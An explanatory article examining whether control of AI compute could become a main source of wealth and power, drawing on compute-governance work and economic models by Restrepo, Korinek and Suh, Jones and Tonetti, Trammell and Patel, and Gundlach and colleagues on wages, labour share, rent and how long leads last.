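# Compute as a source of power in an automated economy: the argument and the evidence

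## What compute is, and what the claim about power says

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. Some economists, AI researchers and strategists argue that compute could become a main source of wealth and power if machines take over most of the work that people now do. They reason that software doing a person's job needs processors rather than a wage, so the income and influence people now get from their skills would go to whoever controls the processors. Whether this would happen depends on economics, engineering, law and force, and many people accept one part of the argument but reject another.

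### What the chips do

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Using it requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip is a processor built to do them in parallel. Two designs dominate, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Nvidia sells graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for drawing images and handle many kinds of parallel arithmetic. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a custom chip for the particular calculations that AI models need. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 analysis from Georgetown University, estimated that the same AI work would cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips.

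Developers use the chips in two ways. In training, they feed the model data and repeatedly adjust its weights to improve its outputs. In inference, the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions, writes code or translates text. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a model gives a great many answers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged that inference already used most AI compute, and cited an estimate of 90% for Amazon's cloud business.

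Inference would turn compute into labour. If one copy of a model needs *c* operations a second to do one person's job, a firm whose chips can perform *C* operations a second can employ *C/c* artificial workers at once. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running each further copy takes more chips. The firm can also get more workers by lowering *c*. Algorithmic progress does this through methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is the physical amount of compute multiplied by the gain from those methods, so if new methods halve *c*, the effective compute of the same chips doubles.

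FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters of chips able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at the second threshold, running at full speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the first. At 40% of full speed it would take 29 days.

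Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

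The H100-equivalent measure uses chips' rated speeds. It can be quite misleading for inference, because how fast a model runs also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a late-2026 estimate that capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Estimates of the number of artificial workers based on H100-equivalents may therefore be far from accurate.

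### Owning, renting and denying

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes how chips are made and reach their users. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that etch the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to fabricate chips designed by Nvidia, Google and others, and combines the chips with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Server makers then mount the chips in racks, data centres power and cool them, and cloud companies rent them out. A step in this process is a chokepoint if so few firms or states control it that they can deny it to others. ASML's machines are the clearest example, because no other company makes them.

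Anyone who wants to run a computation must possess chips or rent them. Much of the renting goes through the hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies (usually counted as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Sastry and colleagues point out that in either case, whoever possesses the chip can generally stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting the power. Using compute differs enough from owning it that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute developers use from the compute they own.

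A deal from May 2026 shows that one company can own compute while another uses it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leased the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed the rival AI developer xAI that February. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs* reports that the lease covers more than 222,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*. Musk also said his company would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would judge whether it had, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

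Owning compute is only one way to deny it to others. Export controls are government rules that require a licence to sell or transfer a technology abroad, and a government can refuse the licence without owning any chips. ASML could withhold lithography machines from a chipmaker without running a data centre. Asking who has compute therefore also means asking whether they have it to use, to rent out, or to withhold.

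The idea that chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI comes in large part from Sastry and colleagues. They describe chips as detectable, because a large cluster draws megawatts of power and fills a building that satellites can see; as excludable, because one user's computation takes up capacity that nobody else can use at that moment; and as quantifiable, because anyone with access can count them and look up their speeds. They add that a very concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties. Data and algorithms are harder to control because copies spread once someone publishes them, and they cite the US government's failed attempt to restrict an encryption algorithm in the 1970s. They wanted to help public authorities control dangerous AI, but the same physical properties would help a ruler or a monopolist just as much, and they list concentration of power among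 the risks of their own proposal.

### Income, capability and power

People who call compute "power" may mean any of three things. The first is the income that chips earn for their owner. The second is a lead in AI capability, meaning better models than anyone else has, or many more copies at work. The third is power in the strict sense, the ability to make rivals or citizens do what they would otherwise refuse to do.

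Under the Colossus lease, SpaceX got the income and Anthropic got the capacity. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, saw the deal as a blow to the idea that xAI's Grok would remain a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at its date. Musk can threaten to take the chips back, but how much power that gives him depends on how quickly Anthropic could find others.

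The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case of power a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a more specific test, that the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. That is a very high standard. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that for a state facing a nuclear power, it would include undermining the other side's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), those who think AI could meet this standard expect the technology to produce novel weapons and defences.

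Most of the argument about compute requires only something weaker, a decisive advantage. A party has a decisive advantage when its lead is so large and lasting that rivals can neither refuse its terms nor catch up. Even this does not follow from having highly capable AI systems. Grace notes that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies.

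### Five links

Put together, the claim about power is a chain:

1. Machines replace most human labour, so compute becomes the main productive input.
2. Compute stays scarce.
3. A few firms or states hold it.
4. More compute gives a lead that lasts.
5. The holder can turn its position into power, despite law and force.

A prediction that compute will earn high incomes depends only on the first two links. A prediction that those incomes will go to a few also depends on the third, and domination requires all five. Some leverage exists even if the first link never holds, because a government can withhold chips from a rival today, while people still do nearly all the work.

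IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* makes the best-known short argument for treating compute the way states once treated oil. It gives four marks of a strategic resource: scarcity, controllability, concentration and usefulness. Usefulness is relevant to links 1 and 4, scarcity to link 2, and concentration to link 3. Controllability is relevant to link 5, because a holder who cannot deny others access has little bargaining power.

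As evidence that compute is useful, IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. This is good evidence that compute is the main input to making AI, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, where most firms still spend heavily on people. Extending the claim to the whole economy depends on a forecast that compute may, "over the coming decade or decades", become convertible into many forms of mental work. A researcher quoted by IAPS goes further and calls compute "the primary means of production of the future". If the forecast is right, the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, might fall a long way. Economists can use models to work out what would happen to wages and to the earnings of compute under stated assumptions about how well machines replace people, but not whether those assumptions will hold.

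**Scarcity.** A useful thing can still be cheap. Chip owners would get rich from economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep an asset in supply, and they earn it only while supply lags behind demand. IAPS cites as a sign of scarcity that a flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times what one did five years earlier, after inflation. But chip prices are a poor guide to scarcity because each generation does more. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as Nvidia's flagship of 2016 but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Unmet demand is better evidence. In December 2025, a senior Micron executive described the gap between demand and supply for memory as the worst in his 25 years in the industry. A shortage in one year may not last, and the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Market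 prices and investment can show whether buyers are paying scarcity prices now and whether investors expect those prices to continue.

How concentrated compute is depends on whether one counts by country or by firm. IAPS puts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in the United States, but that capacity is divided among firms that compete with and sue one another. Counts of who makes, owns and uses chips can show how few actors hold them, but a count of owners misses anyone who can cut off supply from outside.

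Specialists disagree most about whether an advantage in compute gives a lasting lead. A common objection starts from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024 that matched the performance of GPT-4, from 2023, for roughly a tenth of the training cost. If methods improve that fast, the objection goes, having more chips should matter little. IAPS replies that developers use such savings to build larger models and serve more users, so efficiency and the amount of compute have grown together for a decade. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, had argued that a shortage of chips even helped Chinese firms by forcing them to find efficient methods. IAPS answers that if having fewer chips were an advantage, companies would be selling theirs.

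That seems right, but it shows only that more compute is better than less. The claim that a lead would last is stronger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt it, including that progress may be too continuous for any single step to be decisive, and that a rival can steal a model's weights and catch up without repeating the research. The thief would still need chips to run the copies, so theft erases a lead in model quality more easily than a lead in the number of copies running.

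Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's guide, argues that technologies usually spread and that a small group with a head start still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The leading companies now spend many times that budget, so they would need a smaller jump, but this doesn't refute his argument.

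Three kinds of evidence bear on this link. Mathematical models can show under what conditions a lead grows or shrinks. Statistical studies can show how strongly performance has correlated with compute, and how soon others reach the same performance with less compute. Export controls come closest to an experiment, since they can show how a capable rival fares when a government restricts its supply of compute, and how far a government can restrict that supply.

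**Power.** Christiano also thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to lose many of its productive assets to confiscation by force than to start seizing other people's. The properties that Sastry and colleagues list support this view, because a data centre that is easy to find, count and disconnect is also easy for a government to seize. Hardware that gives a company power over its customers may also give the state power over the company. The fifth link could then be strong for governments and weak for firms. Historical comparisons can show what happened to those who controlled earlier strategic goods once buyers found substitutes and governments stepped in. Cases in which someone has used compute as leverage can show who gave way and how long the pressure worked.

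## Economic models in which compute replaces labour

Economists have built many models of an economy in which machines can do any job. In every standard one, the labour share falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, lists six of them and explains why: if machines can do everything people can, and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than the workers. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because they all assume that machines can replace people at everything. They are more useful for working out what else would follow if that happened.

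### Pricing work in compute

The most direct treatment of compute comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides the economy into kinds of work, each labelled ω. Either people or computers can do each kind, and α(ω) is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human effort at it. If *L*(ω) people and *Q*(ω) units of compute are working on ω, the amount of work they complete is

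*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω)/α(ω)

If translating contracts has an α of 5, five units of compute do the work of one translator. An infinite α would mean no amount of compute could do the job.

Restrepo assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that the total amount of compute, *Q*, keeps growing without limit. A world could have AGI in this sense and still have too little compute to use it for much.

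The definition is quite demanding. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy as part of *Q* and assumes that computers can control whatever machines the job needs. For work that depends on a human touch, such as therapy, he assumes that enough compute can make up for whatever the machine lacks, so that α is high but finite. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, the published response to the paper, object that nobody could replace athletes this way, because people watch sport for the human struggle. But they also show that this objection may matter little, because output can still grow without limit if compute can do only some kinds of work, provided that growth in those is enough to keep the whole economy growing. In his slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo adds that even an art form that everyone valued without limit would bring rising wages to only a few people.

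The model depends on a distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo suggests energy, logistics, science and national security as examples. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of the work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded. His candidates include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

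Compute is eventually used for every bottleneck. Suppose that only people did the work at one of them. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of this work would stop growing while everything done with compute kept growing. An extra unit of this work would become more and more valuable, until it was worthwhile to move some compute there, however high its α.

Restrepo argues that this is consistent with the textbook theory of trade. In the usual example, each side specialises in what it is relatively best at, so people might make the wine while AI makes the bread. But the theory doesn't require both sides to specialise. When one country is big enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. Here compute is the big country, so it makes both bread and wine, though people can go on making wine too.

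Once compute is at work on every bottleneck, an hour of human work at ω has an exact equivalent in compute, because it frees α(ω) units for use elsewhere. One can therefore add people's work to the stock of compute as if it were more compute. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + the compute-equivalent of all human work)

where *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Output is proportional to the total because Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. In many models of today's economy, people and machines multiply, so that each makes the other more productive. Here they simply add. Supplementary work that people keep for themselves contributes a further amount, but a bounded one.

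Wages follow from the same formula. A worker's best option is the job they can do that would take the most compute to replace, and their wage converges to *A* times that amount of compute. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead. If the wage were lower, a competing employer would gain by hiring the worker and saving the compute. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than the compute needed to replace their skills would cost, so employers have no reason to replace them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reported this as a prediction that most jobs would survive. Restrepo says only that much of today's work *may* turn out to be supplementary, and he has no estimate of how much.

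A small example shows what happens to the labour share. Suppose there are 100 workers, each worth one unit of compute, and each unit of compute produces one unit of output. For simplicity, there is only one kind of work, so the formula holds from the start.

| Units of compute | Output | Wage of each worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
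| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

Compute grows a thousandfold and output about ninety-twofold, while each worker's wage stays at 1, for a total of 100. Workers' share of output shrinks only because the rest of output grows, so the labour share can fall towards zero without any fall in pay. Whether the workers end up poor depends on how much a wage of 1 buys and on whether they own any compute. If the 100 workers owned all of it in equal parts, each would have an income of 101 in the last row.

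The labour share depends on effective compute, so better algorithms lower it just as more chips do. Halving α, the compute needed to match a worker, for every kind of work doubles compute's income but leaves the wage unchanged, because each unit of compute earns twice as much while each worker is worth half as many units. A worker's wage falls if the compute needed to automate their job falls faster than the average.

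By Restrepo's figures, the world is still above the top row of the table. He puts its computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second, citing an estimate for early 2023, and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. The world's computing capacity would therefore equal that of between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people. (Lichtenberg's article gives 10^18 for all human brains combined, but that is the upper estimate for one brain.) Matching all eight billion would take at least 80,000 times as much compute. If compute doubled every nine months, roughly the recent pace at which chipmakers have been raising output, this would take about 12 years from 2023 on the low estimate for a brain and 17 on the high one. This calculation is crude, since software may need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

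### Whether pay falls

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce what they used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose what they earn with AGI. If competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, this move cannot raise total output, so workers must earn at least as much with AGI as they did before.

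The argument covers only the average, so many individuals could lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and they would have to bid against the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of both.

Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo's model starts from an economy with no compute, whereas today's economy is already partly automated, and the move from partial to full automation could affect workers differently. They cite evidence that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's model also assumes that workers are always paid what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AGI companies could gain overwhelming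 political power, after which this might no longer hold.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh show how much the starting point matters. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Capital in their model means everything productive that people can make more of, including chips, robots and factories.

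In this model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the work that only people can do, but it also lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. Workers stay scarce as long as the amount of capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. Once that ratio exceeds capital per worker, there are too many people for the remaining tasks, so some go back to competing with machines and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

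In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital for each worker, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The wage rises to nearly seven times its starting level when machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then falls by about 85%, returning to its starting level when they can do 91%. Restrepo's theorem holds here too, since pay at the end is no lower than it would be without automation. But his comparison leaves out the peak. Workers today are already somewhere on this path, and if they are near the peak, their pay could fall a long way without contradicting the theorem.

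Saving can prevent the fall, because more capital makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | Assumption about automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, forever | They grow along with output, at about 2% a year |
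| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years come from a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and should not be read as forecasts. The more useful result is that wages can collapse before machines can do everything, and can recover if machines remain unable to do some tasks. Korinek and Suh also find that wages rise again if machines take over research and make the whole economy more productive. A government could instead keep wages growing by slowing automation, but in their simulation it would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation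 would have brought.

In Restrepo's model, how suddenly workers lose out depends on whether compute or know-how is scarce. If compute is scarce, firms automate each kind of work only when they can spare the compute for it, so workers leave that work gradually and their wages change smoothly. If know-how is scarce, the compute is already available, and firms can automate a job as soon as they have a method for doing so. Workers whose skills cannot yet be automated earn large wage premiums temporarily, then lose them all at once.

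Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, because different kinds of work need such different amounts of compute. They also think the process could be slow. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

They are also sceptical about the assumption that compute keeps growing. What a dollar buys in ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. This is not great evidence about AI chips, since Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia's 2016 and 2022 flagships works out at about 60% a year. But they seem right to complain more generally that compute in Restrepo's model grows without anyone having to pay for it. They urge economists to model its production as well.

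### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, accepts that machines might one day do everything, but thinks the gains will arrive slowly. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. According to the Conversable Economist's summary of the essay, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones expects very rapid progress in AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

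Like Korinek and Suh's model, the one in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats tasks as complements. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can make up for another, below one. Every task is then essential, and the scarcest ones limit how much the others can add to output. With an elasticity of one half, for example, an infinite supply of something that takes 2% of spending would raise total output by only about 2%.

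Jones and Tonetti's estimates suggest that most American productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 came from automating more tasks. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines used for tasks already automated, 87% of that growth would not have happened.

They then simulate two future scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

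These numbers are fairly uncertain, because the paper is a preliminary draft and its record of which tasks businesses automated each year comes from asking ChatGPT, which the authors call a "heroic measurement". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives the headline figures from an earlier draft as 4% more output by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks that weak links are the main reason economists and AI developers disagree so much about growth.

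Weak links also affect how much compute earns. While some essential tasks still need people, making compute abundant lowers its price proportionally more than it raises its quantity, so its share of income falls. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares this to water in a desert. A few people who own all the oases can charge a great deal for water, but if they keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell and earn less from it. According to Trammell and Patel, the same would happen with AI as long as people remained a bottleneck, and the labour share might even rise.

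Compute's share of income could therefore fall for years as compute gets cheaper, then rise to nearly all income once machines can do the remaining tasks. A small share now is not evidence against Restrepo's result, and rapid progress in AI supports it only if that progress reaches the tasks that limit the rest of production.

### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel examine who would be rich, which neither Restrepo nor Korinek and Suh try to work out. Korinek and Suh's model can't address the question because a single household owns everything in it. Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when more capital made workers relatively scarce and raised their wages, which counteracted the concentration of wealth. With full automation, that effect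 would disappear.

Trammell and Patel start from how unequally Americans already own capital. The US Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, income inequality would rise to the level of wealth inequality. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. They own 1% of publicly traded shares, while the richest 1% of Americans own 54%. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, have grown from 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19% today.

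After the transition, the people who saved most and earned the highest returns would keep getting richer relative to everyone else, and so would their heirs. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, and that such a tax would need international agreement.

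This will happen only if the rich keep earning more on their savings than others do, families don't squander their fortunes, and no war or expropriation intervenes. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates several other questions that the argument conflates, including how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that AI could do everything while property law stayed the same.

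Trammell and Patel's conclusion, even if correct, is about capital in general. In the future they describe, the rich own shares in everything and don't need to hold chips. For compute in particular to make people rich, it would have to earn more than other investments.

### Income, rent and leverage

The economic rent a chip earns is its income minus the cost of owning it. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that GPUs lose 30% of their value a year. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 and investors want a 10% return. The chip then has to bring in about $4,000 in its first year, of which $3,000 makes up for the loss in value. If it brings in $10,000 because chips are scarce, the other $6,000 is rent. That rent gives people a reason to build more chips, and it shrinks as they do. Chips could in principle receive nearly all of an economy's income without earning any rent.

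Korinek and Suh consider a similar case, in which machines suddenly become able to do a large group of tasks but no one yet has the compute for them. All new investment goes into compute. At first each unit replaces a worker and earns what the worker did. After the last worker has left those tasks, the return on compute falls sharply until it matches the return on other capital. They warn that the adjustment "may last long", so the early owners could do very well, but they also describe chips and chip factories as "clearly reproducible", meaning that more can be built.

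The common return can still be high under competition. In a fully automated economy where only machines are scarce, each new machine adds as much output as the last one, so the return on capital stays high however much of it people build. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, output grows by 18% a year. Everyone with savings does well, and owners of compute have no special advantage.

The outcome changes if production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as the minerals Korinek and Suh add to their model. People then stop adding capital once its return only just covers depreciation and the reward they want for waiting to consume, and growth ends. In the simulation, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even though there are always some tasks machines can't do.

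The formula fixes the mineral owners' share of output in advance at a tenth. If minerals, land or energy are harder to replace than the formula implies, their share would keep rising as machines multiplied. Trammell and Patel put the share of natural resources in world income at about 5% today. They think it would presumably reach 100% if people eventually filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, though that may be a long way off. Landowners would then receive the wealth that people now expect to go to the owners of chips.

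A firm at a chokepoint could collect the rent much sooner. If many companies compete to own chips but all depend on a machine that only one supplier makes, that supplier can raise its price until the chip owners earn only an ordinary return. None of these models includes such a firm, because they all assume competition. Observed prices and profit margins are a better guide than the models to who collects the rent today. Unlike land, a chokepoint may not last, since high prices encourage others to find a way around it.

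Restrepo's formula suggests that even if compute earns most of the income and one owner holds most of the compute, being able to withhold it gives that owner little power over others. The last row of the table has 100 workers and 10,000 units of compute. If one company owns 9,900 of those units and switches them all off, output falls from 10,100 to 200. The company loses 9,900 in income, but the workers still earn 100 and the owners of the other 100 units still earn 100.

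This happens because compute and labour add together in this economy, so nobody needs anyone else's compute to make their own work useful. Threatening to withhold compute would be pointless, as would a strike by workers, who would lose the bargaining power they have now. A threat to withhold something works when others can't produce without it. In the economy that Jones and Tonetti describe, a firm with a tiny share of income could halt all production if it controlled an essential task with no substitute. The people or firms with the most leverage might then not have the largest incomes.

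The example leaves out taxes, which could change the answer. If most people lived on benefits that the state paid for by taxing compute, switching off the compute would hurt them badly. Owners could also threaten to leave. Trammell and Patel note that investors can effectively move capital by building the next machines in another country. At a return of 5% a year, an investor who began with equal amounts in two countries would need around a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax one. At 100%, a year would be enough. A government that depended on such an owner for its revenue would be in a weak position, unless it could coordinate with other governments or seize the machines.

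None of the formal models includes seizure. They contain no police or armies, and no government with interests of its own. Contracts hold, and a company with most of the world's compute sells it at the competitive price. The models also leave out the use of a large income to buy lobbyists or weapons, which is probably a more important route to power than switching off chips. Restrepo suggests that a society could treat compute as a public resource and share out what it earns, but whether the owners of compute would allow this is a political question.

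The models also leave out whether a large owner of compute could remain one. If chipmakers or a government cut an owner off from new chips, then at 30% depreciation a year, the owner's hardware would be worth about a sixth of its purchase price after five years.

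## Mathematical models of whether a lead in compute lasts

A company that keeps buying chips can still lose its lead, because matching its past results costs competitors less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), who give these figures in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that cheaper training also helps the leader. They use "access effect" for the fall in the cost of reaching a given performance, and "performance effect" for the rise in the performance a given budget buys. If everyone gets the same improvements, old capabilities spread while the biggest spender develops new ones.

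The leader's advantage grows if the leader raises its spending faster than others, as the biggest developers have, or keeps its algorithms secret. The advantage shrinks as performance nears a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much by spending more on them. The curves in Pilz and colleagues are only illustrative, though, and how long a lead lasts depends on the shape of the real curve.

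### A gap that widens and then closes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a curve that researchers have fitted to language models. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. They take the loss to be

*L* = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

where *C* is the number of FLOP used in training. No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The rest is reducible, but slowly, since halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

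Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for 10^20 FLOP. Every year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The effective compute of a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 therefore grows 3.92-fold a year. The other developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. Their formula gives these results:

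| Years | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 52 |

The gap widens at first because the richer developer moves down the curve faster. Later it has almost no reducible loss left to remove, while the poorer developer is still improving, so the gap closes. It is widest at

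*t* = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)

which is 0.658/0.197, or about 3.3 years. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, puts the peak at about nine years by the same formula (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten).

The starting budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a developer that froze its budget today would be furthest behind in 3.3 years, whatever it was spending. The peak is therefore not a date after which leads stop mattering. The starting budget does affect the size of the gap, which would peak at about 0.02 instead of 0.20 for a developer that froze its budget at 10^26 FLOP.

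Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model, which is about predicting a fixed body of human text, holds for systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Both methods are now common in frontier training. They also caution that a small difference in average loss could correspond to a large difference in ability. For example, very little text involves arithmetic, but predicting that text well requires knowing the rules. Their check against real AI models gave mixed results. Models sold at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best available, but the data were inconclusive when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute.

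The gap in loss is also a poor measure of delay. At these growth rates, the developer on a fixed budget reaches the leader's year-5 level in year 9.7 and its year-10 level in year 19, so its lag grows from 4.7 years to 9 even as the gap in loss narrows. That would be enough time for a leader that needed only a few years to do something irreversible.

But few serious competitors would freeze their budgets, and no leader could multiply its spending by 3.57 every year for long. Starting from $1,000, it would be spending $338 million after ten years and $114 trillion after twenty, about the world's annual output. A more realistic competitor might have a tenth of the leader's compute and increase its budget just as quickly. In the same model, it would always be about ten months behind, with 43% more reducible loss, so the lead would neither close nor grow.

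### Which measures converge

A year later, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), from the same MIT group, showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the conclusion depends on the measure of performance. They consider measures that never fall as compute increases, and call such a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to nothing even though one developer's compute grows at a faster exponential rate.

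Every bounded measure is meek, since both developers approach the same ceiling. Unbounded measures that grow smoothly are meek only if they grow more slowly than log log *C*. The logarithm of each developer's effective compute grows linearly, and the ratio between the two logarithms settles at ln 14/ln 3.92, or 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference of 0.66, so a measure that grows exactly like log log *C* keeps a fixed gap indefinitely. Raising compute a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, increases log log *C* by only 7%. Hardly any measure grows that slowly, so in practice whether a measure is meek nearly always depends on whether it has a ceiling.

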